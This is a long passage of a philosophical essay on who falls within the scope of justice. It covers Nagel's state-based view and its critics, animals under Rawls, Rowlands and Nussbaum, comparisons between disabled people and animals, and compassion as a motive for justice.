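Nagel's theory does not exclude anyone for being weak, whereas Hume's creatures fall outside justice because they cannot resist. On his view, Chinese and American citizens do not owe one another socioeconomic justice because no authority governs them both, even though China could do the United States enormous harm. A prisoner in Ohio is still a member of American society despite being able to threaten almost nobody. Hume's creatures could also demand equal treatment if they lived under our laws and we claimed authority over them.

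Nagel's argument has less clear implications for Anna. He stresses that a state makes demands on its members' wills, because it expects them to accept its authority and follow its rules. Anna cannot do either. Nagel could answer that the state governs her life and claims to act on her behalf, but he would then have to say that being governed matters more than being able to cooperate.

Power also matters at an earlier stage, because strong countries largely decide which international institutions exist. Nagel says that nobody has to enter the relationship that creates duties of socioeconomic justice, just as nobody has to marry or have children. Rich countries may therefore refuse to create an authority that would make them answerable to the poor. The girl is excluded because an institution is missing, but it may be missing because her country is too weak to insist on it.

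### The tyrant who stops claiming authority

Suppose a king taxes two provinces equally but builds schools only in the north. He tells the southerners that they have a duty to obey him and that his laws serve the whole kingdom. He coerces them and claims to act in their name, so on Nagel's view they can ask why they have no schools. The king then announces that he claims no right to rule the southerners and will shoot anyone who disobeys, but he changes nothing else. Since he no longer claims to act in their name, they seem to have lost their claim to a fair share.

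A. J. Julius objected in *Nagel's Atlas* (2006) that it would be perverse if a ruler could escape the demands of justice by showing his subjects less respect. Harry (2005) noted on the blog Crooked Timber that a draft Julius had posted starts from Nagel's own basic assumptions but concludes that the boundaries of justice are global.

Nagel can reply that the king now commits a different wrong, because ruling people by threats alone violates their human rights. Nagel calls a demand for cooperation without justification "pure coercion". The southerners could condemn the king for taking their money at gunpoint, but they could no longer object that he spends it all on the north, which is also part of their complaint.

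Nagel's treatment of colonial rule offers a better reply. Robert Post, a legal scholar, asked him whether a government imposed from outside owes justice to its subjects, as in a colony or in occupied Germany and Japan after the Second World War. Nagel answered that it does, whether or not colonial rule is unjust in itself. He admitted that this requires a broad interpretation of governing in people's name. On that interpretation, a colonial government acts in its subjects' name because it does not claim to rule by force alone. It expects them to uphold a system of law and presents that system as serving their interests, although they have no part in making it.

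*Colonisation as Legitimate Collective Enterprise?* (2016), a post on a class blog, concludes that Nagel accepts colonial governments as legitimate. This is a misreading, because a government that owes its subjects justice may be treating them very unjustly. But the post also points out that colonial powers justified their rule by appealing to white supremacy, profit and forced conversion. A government that openly ruled for profit would not be claiming to serve its subjects, so on Nagel's view it might owe them less than one that falsely claimed to serve them. To avoid this result, Nagel would have to say that a government acts in people's name whenever it tells them they ought to obey.

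On that interpretation, the king's announcement makes little difference as long as his judges still convict southerners of breaking the law. Defenders of Nagel argue that real states always claim that people have a duty to obey. To escape the demands of justice, the king would have to close the courts and behave like an armed gang. The southerners' lack of a claim to a fair share would then be less strange, since a gang's victims want it to leave them alone, not to divide the loot fairly.

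Nagel could add an argument from another part of his theory. Following Hobbes and Kant, he thinks everyone has a duty to help create and support some lawful state, because basic rights are not secure without one. A king who rules the south by threats prevents the southerners from living under law. He must either let them form their own state or govern them lawfully, in which case he owes them equal treatment. This is probably Nagel's best answer, since it explains why the king gains nothing by dropping his claim. But the southerners still have no direct complaint about the schools until the king governs them lawfully.

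On Nagel's view, a ruler can also end his duties of justice by leaving. Sierra Leone was under British rule until 1961. If colonial subjects have claims of justice, the girl's great-grandparents had them against Britain, and independence would have ended those claims even if it left every income unchanged. This result is much less perverse than the king's case, because the coercion ended too. Britain might still owe compensation for earlier injustice, since Nagel accepts that a society must repair harm it has done, but that compensation would depend on what Britain did, not on how much richer it is today.

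### Borders that coerce outsiders

A state uses force against foreigners too, most obviously at its borders. In *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008), the political philosopher Arash Abizadeh argues that a democratic state must justify coercion to everyone it coerces. Border guards coerce both citizens and foreigners who want to enter, so he thinks foreigners must have some say in a state's border policy.

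Nagel had already considered immigration laws. He says a state enforces them against outsiders but not in their name, and does not ask outsiders to accept them. He thinks the laws need only respect human rights, which may require a state to admit people in extreme danger, such as refugees.

This sounds uncomfortably like the king's excuse. The cases differ, because the king controls the southerners' whole lives, while a border closes off one option to people who usually have a state of their own. But if a man enters the United States illegally, a court may convict him of breaking a law he should have obeyed. If colonial courts showed that a government was claiming authority over its subjects, it is hard to see why this court does not show that the United States is claiming authority over him. Broadening Nagel's interpretation makes it easier for him to answer Julius but harder to answer Abizadeh.

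Nagel could reply that states do not claim their immigration laws serve the interests of the people they keep out. That would distinguish border control from colonial rule as he describes it, but it would also bring back the problem of the colonial government that rules openly for profit. Abizadeh's argument is limited too, because a say in border policy would not in itself give foreigners a claim to equal incomes.

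### Between rescue and equal shares

In *Extra rempublicam nulla justitia?* (2006), Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel distinguish a strong and a weak version of Nagel's thesis. In the strong version, people who do not share a state have only humanitarian duties to one another. In the weak version, only the demand for equality depends on the state, so people in different countries can owe one another more than humanitarian duties but less than equality. Cohen and Sabel accept for the sake of argument that full equality may require a state.

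Cohen and Sabel use the WTO and the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for labour standards, as examples. A poor country can formally leave the WTO, but leaving is hardly a practical option. They think that when such a body makes rules people cannot realistically avoid, it must give some weight to the interests of everyone affected and give them reasons for its decisions. On this view, the cotton farmer could complain that negotiators ignored him, even though he is neither starving nor asking for an American income.

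Nagel anticipated a version of this objection. He compares his relationship with someone in the Philippines who assembles his computer to his relationship with a Californian who picks his lettuce, and doubts that he owes the worker in the Philippines a weaker form of justice. He regards WTO membership as voluntary, however costly it is for a country to leave, and he finds a sliding scale of justice less plausible than either one standard for everyone or his own two standards.

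The weakest part of Nagel's defence is his claim that international institutions create no special duties beyond the terms of the bargain. He says that morality has many levels and that even voluntary associations create special duties, so he needs a reason why these institutions don't. He also calls some farm subsidies indecent even when nobody starves because of them, which suggests a duty beyond rescue. Cohen and Sabel's argument seems to defeat the strong version of his thesis. But a fair hearing at the WTO does not pay for a school, so their argument would do little for the girl in Sierra Leone.

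### Reciprocity in place of coercion

Andrea Sangiovanni agrees with Nagel that equality is a special demand among people who share a state, but he doesn't think coercion explains why. In *Global Justice, Reciprocity, and the State* (2007), he imagines an attack that disables a country's police and army. The citizens go on paying taxes and obeying the law. The state can no longer force anyone to do anything, but it would be odd if the poor lost their claims against the rich for that reason.

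Sangiovanni thinks citizens of a state owe one another a fair return for what each contributes. By paying taxes and obeying the law, they provide the security and the system of property that everyone needs to pursue a plan of life. A rich lawyer could not have earned her fortune without these goods. International bodies depend on states for most of them, so he thinks cooperation across borders creates weaker demands of justice.

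Nagel could drop the requirement of force and say that citizens still live under an authority they never chose and cannot reject. This would preserve most of his theory, despite his emphasis on coercion, because the main contrast would then be between voluntary and involuntary arrangements.

Sangiovanni's theory explains why the king owes the southerners a fair return for their taxes and obedience, whatever he says about his authority. It is harder to apply to Anna, who does not pay taxes or knowingly obey the law. Sangiovanni could borrow Lister's argument that reciprocity limits only what people owe to those who could contribute but refuse. Without that argument, his theory implies that we owe foreigners less because they contribute less to our institutions, and we might owe Anna nothing for the same reason.

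### Responsibility for inequality

Miklosi (2016), in *Collective responsibility and the scope of justice*, suggests that Nagel connects justice with central authority because he assumes an inequality is unjust only if some agent is responsible for it. Millions of people buying and selling can make one region poor although none of them did anything wrong. Unless they form a group that is itself responsible, nobody is responsible for the inequality, so on this assumption it is not unjust.

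Miklosi draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit to explain when a group counts as an agent. Three judges, for example, might have to decide whether a builder is liable for breaking a contract. The first thinks there was a contract and the builder broke it. The second thinks there was a contract but he kept to it. The third thinks he failed to do what the document required, but that it was not a valid contract. Two judges believe there was a contract and two believe the builder broke its terms, but two think he is not liable. The court needs a procedure to reach a consistent decision, and that procedure may produce a verdict that most of the judges reject. A group with such a procedure can make decisions that are not just the sum of its members' opinions. States have procedures of this kind and the power to enforce the results, but the world market has neither.

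This reconstruction is helpful, though Miklosi does not attribute its details to Nagel and rejects its conclusion. Miklosi denies that every injustice must have an agent responsible for it. He also argues that, even if he is wrong about that, standards of justice would apply to the system of states as a whole on Nagel's own account of authority. Governments rely on one another to recognise their borders, so it makes some sense to ask whether the whole system is fair. Nagel would reply that no central body runs the system.

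In *Coercion and the limits of justice*, Blanco Brotons (2020) doubts that coercion can mark the boundary between justice within states and relations beyond them. He criticises both Nagel and Michael Blake, who reached a conclusion similar to Nagel's by arguing that coercion restricts people's autonomy and so needs a special justification.

Another criticism is historical. *States are not basic structures* (2019), a working paper by the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò, argues that treating states as separate units fits awkwardly with the colonial conquests that created the present system. Nagel can accept the history, since he says that borders have accidental causes. But it makes his starting point look less neutral, because some countries became rich partly by ruling others and then became separate from them.

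### Unjust power before justice

Nagel does not expect people to build a just global authority from scratch. He thinks governments want stronger international bodies to deal with problems such as climate change, but fear the demands for democracy and fair shares that would follow. He argues that in the history of states, rulers usually concentrated power for their own purposes first, and their subjects later pressed them to use it fairly.

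Nagel's main example is the United States. The thirteen former colonies would not all have joined without protection for slavery, so the union began with a grave injustice. Lincoln fought to preserve the union because he saw that progress towards democracy and justice depended on keeping the whole territory under one government. Later campaigners for equality could then make their demands of a government with the power to meet them.

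Nagel therefore suspects that global justice is most likely to begin with unjust global institutions that the strongest states find tolerable. People could later try to reform these institutions without destroying them. He writes that "the path from anarchy to justice must go through injustice". He offers this as historical speculation, not as a moral argument, and says it does not depend on whether he or the cosmopolitans are right about justice.

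The prediction gives poor countries a reason to support institutions that favour the rich at first, but relying on it is risky. The American union took more than seventy years and a civil war to abolish slavery. Nagel says rulers sometimes took demands for reform seriously because they feared revolution. If that is how unjust power usually becomes just, it may stay unjust wherever the people under it are too weak to threaten it.

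## Animals, species membership and justice

Fear of revolt has sometimes led rulers to treat their subjects more fairly, but farmers have no such fear of their animals. Animals cannot vote, sue or strike, and people who feel threatened by one can usually kill it. Nussbaum observes in her lectures that no person or nation has ever dominated other people as human beings dominate other species. In *Why Not Noah's Ark?* (1989), Barry thinks Hume's circumstances of justice explain this domination well, and also explain why victorious armies enslaved the people they defeated. But he treats them there as an account of when moral constraints work in practice, not as a theory of justice.

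### Compassion without a claim

Rawls thinks it is wrong to be cruel to animals or to wipe out a species. He says we have duties of compassion and humanity towards animals because they can feel pleasure and pain. Animals therefore matter for their own sake in his view, unlike in Kant's, which held that we should be kind to them only because cruelty to animals makes people crueller to one another. But Rawls does not think we owe animals justice, because they lack the two moral powers.

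Rowlands (2009), in *Animal Rights*, points out that Rawls is hesitant in *A Theory of Justice*, where he writes that his criterion "presumably" excludes animals. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, quote a firmer claim from *Political Liberalism*, that the two moral powers are both necessary and sufficient for being a full and equal member of society in questions of political justice. They argue that neither power requires sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. An AI system that felt nothing could then in principle be a person on Rawls's account, although they do not believe any current system has the two powers. If they are right, his account could include a machine that cannot suffer while still excluding pigs and other animals that can.

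Suppose a farmer keeps a sow in a crate too narrow for her to turn around. Nussbaum argues that compassion alone does not imply that anyone is to blame, since we also feel it for a man dying of a disease that is nobody's fault. Rawls could add that causing the sow to suffer is wrong. But if her treatment is a matter of justice, she also has an entitlement, so the farmer has wronged the sow herself and somebody could complain on her behalf.

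The sow's entitlement would also take priority over convenience. Lawmakers may weigh a duty of compassion against the price of pork, but for Rawls they may not sacrifice what justice requires to make food cheaper. Under his theory, a legislature could still ban the crates, but if it chose not to, the sow would have no complaint of injustice.

One response is that some animals have the moral powers, at least to a degree. *Rawls and Animal Moral Personality* (2023) cites social play and animals' dislike of unequal treatment as signs of a sense of justice within their own groups. In a 2003 experiment, Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal found that capuchin monkeys often refused cucumber after seeing another monkey get a grape for the same task. However, the monkeys may not object to unequal treatment when they are the ones who get more, and this argument would help few of the animals people eat.

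### Hiding one's species behind the veil

Rowlands tries to include animals in the social contract without having to show that they can reason. He thinks Rawls uses an imagined agreement only to work out what we already believe about equality, whereas for Hobbes the agreement itself makes actions right or wrong. Like Stark, he denies that Rawls's theory needs the condition of rough equality, which he considers a leftover from Hobbes's theory.

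Rowlands then argues as follows:

1. People are not entitled to benefits that come from characteristics they did nothing to earn.
2. The veil of ignorance therefore hides characteristics such as race, sex and natural talent.
3. Nobody earned being human or being rational.
4. The veil should therefore hide these too.

Rowlands imagines a soul between lives. God lets it choose the moral principles of the world it will enter, but does not tell it which creature it will become. The soul need not worry about becoming a rock, because a rock feels nothing, so the principles protect only sentient creatures. But the soul could become a pig, and a pig killed for pork loses its life, while a person who gives up pork loses a pleasure. Rowlands concludes that the soul would choose a world where people do not eat animals unless they must.

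The philosopher Peter Carruthers rejects this kind of extension in *Contractualism and Animals*. He thinks contract theory is attractive because it explains where morality comes from and why people care about it. The explanation is that rational agents need rules they can all freely accept. He argues that this explanation no longer works if those agents must allow for the possibility of being hens. He also objects that giving animals representatives behind the veil is circular, because morality would then be whatever rational agents would agree to if they already believed that animals matter.

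Rowlands replies that morality can develop beyond its origins. This answers the point about where morality comes from, but not the charge of circularity. He accepts that the contract only spells out a prior commitment to equality, so it gives somebody who doesn't think a pig's interests count no reason to put their species behind the veil of ignorance. *Is there a Rawlsian Argument for Animal Rights?* (2016) also denies that Rawls is committed to the principle about unearned characteristics in the argument's first step.

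Hiding species behind the veil of ignorance would also change the content of Rawls's theory. Rowlands says it would bring non-rational beings under the difference principle. A surgeon could then earn more than a cleaner only if this benefited the worst-off creature, which might be a caged hen. Primary goods such as income and liberties do not measure how well a hen's life is going, so the theory would have to drop them too. It would keep the veil but little of the account of a fair society that Rawls used the veil to support.

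Carruthers prefers to protect animals indirectly, through the feelings of people who care about them. He admits that this gives no support to campaigners against factory farms, because a farmer could tell them, "If it upsets you, don't think about it". His approach also makes it hard to explain why someone should not torture a cat in private. Until July 2025, Italy's criminal code listed cruelty under crimes against "the feeling for animals", which fits Carruthers's view. A law that took effect that month changed the heading to crimes "against animals" and increased the penalties.

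### Nussbaum's standard for each species

Nussbaum begins with wonder at the complexity of living things. Asterisk's *The Virtue of Wonder*, a review of her book *Justice for Animals* (2023), describes this as amazement at how an animal lives and curiosity about why it behaves as it does. Nussbaum thinks wonder suggests that it is good for a creature to flourish as the kind of thing it is, and wrong for others to prevent this. Wonder alone does not show that animals have entitlements, since people also wonder at volcanoes, so she adds the idea of an animal as an agent that pursues its own good.

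Nussbaum limits justice to sentient animals, which she described in an interview with the journalist Hope Reese as those that can feel pain and have a point of view on the world. She included vertebrates and many invertebrates, but said that scientists thought crustaceans and insects probably did not qualify. Britain had already recognised crabs and lobsters as sentient in a 2022 law, and in December 2025 its government said that boiling them alive was not an acceptable way to kill them. Nussbaum can accept that these animals are sentient without changing her theory, because she wants people to judge sentience by current knowledge.

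Nussbaum's theory of justice gives weight to individual animals, not to a larger population or to the survival of a species as such, though she notes that people usually drive species to extinction by harming their members. The political theorist David Schlosberg goes further and extends the capabilities approach to ecosystems, as *Saving the Polar Bear, Saving the World* explains.

Nussbaum keeps the headings of the human capabilities list for every animal, but what they require depends on the characteristic life of its species. Declawing a cat is probably wrong even if it is painless, because a cat needs claws to live as cats do. A rabbit loses nothing by not having a vote. Animals with more complex lives can suffer more kinds of harm, but Nussbaum does not infer that they are worth more. On her view, an animal can also be entitled to something it does not know it is missing. A pig kept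 indoors all its life cannot long for a field, but it is still entitled to room to move and explore.

### Trustees and courts

Animals cannot claim any of this for themselves, so Nussbaum wants human guardians to be able to go to court for them, as they do for children. She cites a June 2000 judgment about circus animals kept in cramped cages, in which the High Court of the Indian state of Kerala said that animals too are entitled to a dignified existence. In *Embracing a new philosophy that demands dignity and justice for animals*, Nussbaum (2022) calls her approach a "virtual constitution" that nations and regions can consult when writing their own laws. She looks to national law because international efforts to hold people accountable for injustice have had little success even when the victims are human.

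American courts have been less receptive. The Nonhuman Rights Project, a campaign group, sought the release of five elephants from a Colorado zoo through habeas corpus, the procedure for challenging unlawful detention. In January 2025 the state's supreme court ruled unanimously that only persons can use the procedure and that an elephant is not a person. The group had stressed the elephants' intelligence and autonomy. Nussbaum criticises this "so-like-us" approach, as she calls it, for judging animals by how much they resemble humans. On her view, the elephants have a claim because they need space and company. But a judge could hardly enforce that claim until legislators wrote it into law.

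A trustee also has to find out what an animal wants. Hens will push through a heavy door to reach a nest, which is some evidence of how much a nest matters to them. A supporter would use similar evidence to interpret Anna's wishes. But like guardians who vote for disabled people, the trustee may have interests of his own, so a poultry farmer would be a poor choice of trustee for hens.

### Fellow creatures and fellow citizens

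The philosopher Christine Korsgaard reaches similar conclusions from Kant. In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), she argues that when we pursue food or avoid pain, we treat these things as mattering absolutely and expect others to respect our pursuit. Yet they are good for us because our lives can go well or badly, not because we can reason. So we must accept that what is good for any other creature whose life can go well or badly matters too. Only rational beings can make moral laws, but they have reason to make them for every creature that has a good of its own.

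This brings the distinction between framers and beneficiaries into a Kantian theory. A contractarian could reply that he demands respect only from people who can demand it from him. Leonardo's *Justice for Animals*, another review of Nussbaum's book, reports that she admires Korsgaard for treating animals as ends in themselves but rejects her claim that only humans can assign value. Nussbaum thinks animals also make moral evaluations, for instance when they act altruistically in ways they learned from others. The sow's need to turn round counts on both views, so the disagreement makes little difference in her case.

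Korsgaard's argument explains why a fox matters, but not whether a town should pay for its medical care. In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue that all sentient animals have basic rights, such as the right not to be killed or confined, and that our further duties to them depend on their relationship to us. Domesticated animals should be citizens, because people brought them into human society and bred them to depend on it. Wild animals form sovereign communities whose territory people should respect. Foxes, rats and pigeons that live in towns are denizens, who may stay but have fewer claims and fewer duties than citizens. The town would therefore owe medical care to a dog, but not usually to a fox.

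Donaldson and Kymlicka draw on Francis and Silvers's work on intellectual disability to explain how a dog can be a citizen. The dog shows what it likes, and people who know it well interpret this and act on it. Dogs can also learn not to bite, which is a modest way of following social rules. The account is harder to apply to a hen in a flock of thousands, because her keeper cannot know her as an individual. Applying it to her would require changing farms greatly or abolishing them.

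### Comparing disabled people with animals

Using a theory of disability to explain the status of dogs touches on a bitter dispute. The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer made a comparison between disabled people and animals famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). The argument is roughly this:

1. What makes it wrong to kill an individual, or to experiment on it, must be something about that individual.
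2. Belonging to a species is no more relevant than belonging to a race.
3. Some people with profound intellectual disabilities reason and communicate no better than a pig or a dog.
4. So we should not do to a pig what we would refuse to do to them.

The argument requires only consistency, which we could achieve by treating pigs better or by treating Anna worse. Singer mainly wants to improve the treatment of animals, but he has also defended letting parents end the lives of some severely disabled newborns. In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), Jeff McMahan concludes that killing animals is more serious than most people suppose, and that killing human beings with the most severe cognitive impairments is less serious than they suppose.

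Nussbaum argues that species still matters even though abilities overlap, and a chimpanzee may be better than a very young child at seeing things from another's point of view. A chimpanzee gets on well with other chimpanzees without language, so nobody owes it expensive language lessons. But a boy with Down syndrome has to live among people, and "has no option of flourishing as a happy chimpanzee". Society therefore owes him health care, schooling and a public that welcomes him.

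Kittay appeals to relationships instead. In *At the Margins of Moral Personhood* (2005) she compares belonging to the human species with belonging to a family. Parents do not test a baby's intelligence before deciding whether they owe it anything, and Sesha, like everyone else, is some mother's child. She also objects that philosophers who compare people like Sesha with animals usually know very little about them. McMahan replies that a racist could appeal to special ties in the same way.

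McMahan also has a good counterexample to the species standard. He imagines a chimpanzee that gene therapy has made as clever as a ten-year-old child. Brain damage then reduces it to the abilities of an ordinary chimpanzee. By the standard of its species it lacks nothing, but it has clearly suffered a terrible loss.

The case of Nim Chimpsky, a real chimpanzee, raises a related difficulty. In the 1970s researchers placed him as an infant with a family in New York and had people teach him signs. They later sent him back to a research colony in Oklahoma, where he had to learn to live among chimpanzees. What people owed Nim surely depended on how they had raised him as well as on his species. This suggests that much of the force of Nussbaum's example comes from the community an individual has to live in. Anna would then have a claim to human company and legal protection because she has no other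 community, and that claim would not weaken if a chimpanzee outscored her on a test.

Whether the species standard demeans Anna depends on how people use it. It can help officials decide what to offer a disabled child, since they might conclude that he needed very little if they looked only at what he could already do. But Nussbaum also uses the standard to judge how a life has gone. She calls the life of a severely disabled child tragic, in a way that a chimpanzee's is not, and finds something "blighted and disharmonious" in it. Kittay's description of Sesha's happiness is a strong reason to doubt this judgment, and Nussbaum does not need to make it. She can say that Anna should have had every chance to learn to speak without adding that her life is a tragedy because she could not. Once speech is out of reach, the standard gives little further guidance, and Anna's carers must look to what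 pleases and frightens her.

### Predators and prey

If a gazelle is entitled to live out its life, it may seem that people should protect it from lions. The lion is not to blame for hunting, but people might still have a duty to stop it. As Rowlands says, a baby firing a loaded gun at passers-by is not to blame either, and we should still take the gun away.

He answers that someone behind the veil might turn out to be the lion, and would not choose to starve. Protection could harm even the gazelle, because without predators the herd would grow until disease and hunger killed many gazelles. He concludes that we should leave predators and prey alone. This is sensible advice at present, but neither of his reasons would apply if people could feed lions on meat grown from cells and limit the herds with contraceptives.

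Donaldson and Kymlicka argue that wild animal communities are sovereign, and that outsiders should not take one over just because its members eat one another. Critics answer that if most of the young in a human country starved or died violently, we would call it a failed state and try to help.

Nussbaum argues that killing small animals has no value in itself, but that a tiger suffers if it cannot use its hunting instincts. The Bronx Zoo found that a large ball on a rope, with the weight and resistance of a gazelle, seemed to satisfy its tiger. The ball relieves the tiger's frustration, but the zoo must still feed it meat.

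Her theory has conflicting implications for wild animals. She hopes for "the gradual supplanting of the natural by the just", which suggests reducing predation wherever possible. But she also values each species' autonomy, and hunting and fleeing are a large part of how lions and gazelles live. Kerala's school meals let poor children study without going hungry, but a comparable solution for lions and gazelles would put both under permanent human management, and neither would then live the characteristic life of its species.

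### When human and animal thresholds conflict

Some conflicts between people and animals are easy to settle, because people would lose little by giving way. Nussbaum would ban fur and the close confinement of farm animals. She hesitates over a complete ban on meat, because nobody knew when she wrote how it would affect the environment or the health of the world's children, and because she is unsure that painlessly killing an animal after a good life is always wrong. Rowlands is stricter, though he makes an exception for people such as the Inuit where they cannot survive without meat. He gives no weight to jobs in the meat industry, because people behind the veil of ignorance would be deciding whether to have such an industry at all, and because the abolition of slavery was right even though it ruined many livelihoods.

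Medical research is a harder case, and Nussbaum would allow some experiments that sicken or kill animals if a major human capability depends on them. She wants researchers to use animals with simpler forms of sentience where possible, house them decently, relieve their suffering and keep looking for alternatives such as computer simulation. Even then, she says, the experiments violate the animals' basic entitlements, and people should publicly acknowledge this.

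If a vaccine trial would kill a hundred monkeys but save ten thousand children, Nussbaum could permit it. Under her theory, she would have to forbid the same trial on a hundred people like Anna, however many children it saved. The species standard does not explain the difference, because it identifies what a monkey and a human being each need to flourish, and both need to stay alive. Kittay's appeal to special ties does not explain it either. People generally may put their own families first, so a mother may feed her own child before a stranger's, but she may not take a stranger's kidney to save her child.

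## Compassion as a motive for justice without mutual advantage

Anna or a caged hen can have a claim under a theory that gives no one a motive to honour it. Michael Bérubé raised this problem when he wrote about his son Jamie. He asked why, if we can imagine a society that helps people like Jamie to reach their full potential, we might seek to create it at all. Nussbaum quotes his question at the head of her lecture on disability, just below Gauthier's remark about the cost of care.

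Strong people have the least obvious reason to comply. In the earlier example, A loses 3 units and C gains 8 if the harmless C is included, so A has no selfish reason to include him. But suppose A cares about C and values each unit C receives at half a unit of his own. C's 8 units are then worth 4 to A, more than the 3 he loses. Any value above three-eighths would be enough, so A can still care more about himself than about C. If his concern drops to a third, however, he will want to leave C out again.

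Nussbaum thinks that people live together partly because they want others to do well, and that they count the good of others as part of their own.

### Hume's humanity and Rawls's sense of justice

Hume thought that self-interest first led people to set up rules of property. Taylor (2015), in *Justice, Sympathy and the Command of our Esteem*, explains that sympathy comes later. Once the rules exist, we share the distress of people harmed by a cheat, even if he hasn't harmed us, and so we come to condemn injustice in general. Parents and politicians then train children to feel this way. But this sympathy supports rules that people made out of self-interest, and those rules don't cover the powerless creatures Hume imagined.

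To protect these creatures, Hume relies on humanity, a disinterested preference for others' happiness over their misery. Zagorac argues that humanity could extend very widely but is limited in practice. We can feel it for people who will never repay us or who do not know that we exist. Yet Hume also says that a man naturally loves his children better than his nephews, and his cousins better than strangers. Such a man might wish the creatures well and still take their land when his children needed it. On Taylor's reading, human beings could give the creatures rights, but a human being would have to complain whenever someone violated those rights. People would then need enough humanity to bind themselves by law, not just to be gentle when that was easy.

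Rawls describes a different motive in the last part of *A Theory of Justice*. Children come to love parents who love them, and later to trust companions who do their share. As adults they become attached to just institutions that have benefited them and the people they care about. At each stage people respond in kind to what others have done for them. This explains well why a citizen might pay his taxes when he could safely cheat. If his country's institutions already provide for Anna, he will support her too, as part of doing his share. It is less clear why he would want to include her if they did not, since she has done nothing for him to return.

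### What compassion involves

In *Upheavals of Thought* (2001), Nussbaum argues that emotions are judgments about what matters to our lives, not mere surges of feeling. Her main example of compassion comes from Sophocles. The Greek army abandons the soldier Philoctetes on an island because his infected foot stinks and his screams disturb their worship. Ten years later they need his bow to win the Trojan War, so they send the young commander Neoptolemus to trick him out of it. Neoptolemus gets the bow, but after watching Philoctetes in agony he gives it back. He gains nothing by returning it, and his side may lose the war.

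She concludes that compassion consists of three judgments:

1. Something seriously bad has happened to someone.
2. The person did not deserve it, or did not deserve so much of it.
3. The person matters to me, as someone whose good is among my own goals.

Nussbaum thinks these judgments are enough for compassion. Making them is usually painful, but she does not think compassion requires any further feeling. Nor does it require empathy, which is imagining another person's experience. An actor can empathise with a villain he despises, and a torturer can use empathy to choose what will hurt most.

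The person who feels compassion decides what counts as serious. Nussbaum imagines a Roman aristocrat who weeps because his shipment of peacocks' tongues is late, and a malnourished woman in rural India who thinks her life is going well because she has known nothing better. We should pity the woman and not the aristocrat, whatever each of them feels. Relying on the onlooker's judgment is sensible about hunger, but it can go badly wrong about disability. Nussbaum cites Adam Smith's example of a man who has lost his reason and laughs and sings, unaware of his misery. Kittay would ask how Smith knows that the man is miserable. In the early 1990s, disabled protesters outside a British charity telethon used the slogan "Piss on Pity" because they thought such appeals presented their lives as tragedies.

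Judgments of desert are just as open to influence. Nussbaum reports the sociologist Candace Clark's finding that Americans are less ready than Europeans to see poverty as bad luck. She also cites Michele Landis, who argued that Franklin Roosevelt won support for the New Deal, his 1930s programme of relief and public works, by presenting economic ruin as a disaster like a flood or a dust storm. More people came to believe that the poor were not to blame for their poverty, although their actual responsibility for it had not changed.

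### Compassion without shared vulnerability

Aristotle thought that we pity others only for misfortunes that we or our loved ones might also suffer. Rousseau agreed, and said that kings have no pity for their subjects because they count on never being ordinary human beings. If they are right, someone powerful enough to feel safe from every misfortune cannot feel compassion.

Nussbaum doubts that a belief in shared vulnerability is strictly necessary for compassion. Many religious people believe in a God who cannot starve but pities those who do, and the idea is coherent. We also feel for animals because they have no legal rights, although we do not expect to lose our own. In her view, thinking "this could happen to me" helps people judge that someone else matters, and she calls it "not necessary, but usually very important".

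This shows that an invulnerable being could have compassion, not that a very powerful human being is likely to. Behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, the king would consider the peasant's position out of self-interest. Nussbaum lets him know that he is the king and asks him to care about the peasant anyway. Rousseau would rightly tell him that he is not safe from illness, loss and death, since nobody escapes them. But a king on a secure throne can be fairly sure that he will never go hungry, and quite sure that he will never belong to another species.

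An objector might say the theory explains very little, because it claims only that people help those they already care about. Nussbaum accepts part of this. She says she is getting a limited ethics out of a limited ethics, and denies that anyone has to create concern from nothing. Babies take an interest in human faces from the start, and children love particular people before they can reason about fairness, so the task is to extend a concern they already have. This is a good answer to someone who thinks everybody is selfish. It is less helpful with a ruler who cares only about his own family, because explaining what he lacks cannot make him want it.

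### How societies extend and narrow concern

In *Political Emotions* (2013), Nussbaum asks how a whole society might extend compassion. She argues that just institutions need emotional support because they require people to make sacrifices for strangers, and that liberal philosophers, including Rawls, have said too little about how to provide it. She looks for sources of this support in political speeches, school lessons, songs, monuments and parks.

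One of Nussbaum's examples is the Crown Fountain in Chicago, where two glass towers show enormous video portraits of the city's residents. Every few minutes a face purses its lips and water pours out onto the children below. People of different races and ages get wet together, which she thinks teaches them, in a small way, not to find one another's bodies disgusting. Another example is the Vietnam Veterans Memorial in Washington, where visitors see their reflections in the polished stone behind the names of the dead.

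Public ritual does not always change what people do. In *Compassion & terror*, Nussbaum discusses Euripides's *Trojan Women*, which invited Athenians to grieve for the conquered women of Troy. The Athenians had recently voted to kill the men of Melos, a rebellious colony, and enslave its women and children. She thinks the play should at least have made the audience uneasy. But the Trojan queen prays to Zeus as if he were chairman of the Athenian council, so the audience may have pitied her as a fellow Greek without thinking of Melos.

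Nussbaum discusses how disgust, shame and fear can narrow concern. People who are disgusted by their own bodies may project dirt and smell onto another group and come to see its members as less than human. She quotes Primo Levi's account of Jews whom the Nazis transported without toilets. When they had to squat beside the tracks, German passengers looked at them with open disgust. The guards had created the conditions that seemed to confirm the prejudice. Shame can have a similar effect, because someone who cannot bear his own weakness may hate people who remind him of it. Fear draws attention back to one's own safety.

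In a review of *Political Emotions*, Furtak worries about Nussbaum's remarks on the irrationality of fear in general. Fear of illness or unemployment can be reasonable, and can lead people to support insurance that also protects others.

A government that shapes its citizens' feelings might shape them badly. Nussbaum would guard against this by protecting dissenters and letting artists criticise the nation as well as celebrate it. This will not stop a government determined to spread disgust, but it gives its opponents a chance to answer.

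### Helping when it is easy to leave

If people help others only to relieve their own distress, they should walk away whenever that is easier. The psychologist C. Daniel Batson and his colleagues tested this in 1981 with 44 women students. Each watched another student, Elaine, apparently receive painful electric shocks, and then had the chance to take her place. If they declined, some would have to keep watching, while others could leave. The researchers also led half the students to believe that Elaine shared their values and interests, and half to believe that she did not.

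Among students who thought Elaine was unlike them, 64 per cent took her place if they would otherwise have to watch, but only 18 per cent did so if they could leave. Among those who thought she was like them, 82 per cent took her place when leaving was hard and 91 per cent when it was easy. Most of this second group seem to have wanted to help Elaine, not just to stop feeling upset. But each condition had only 11 students, so a few different decisions would have changed the percentages a good deal.

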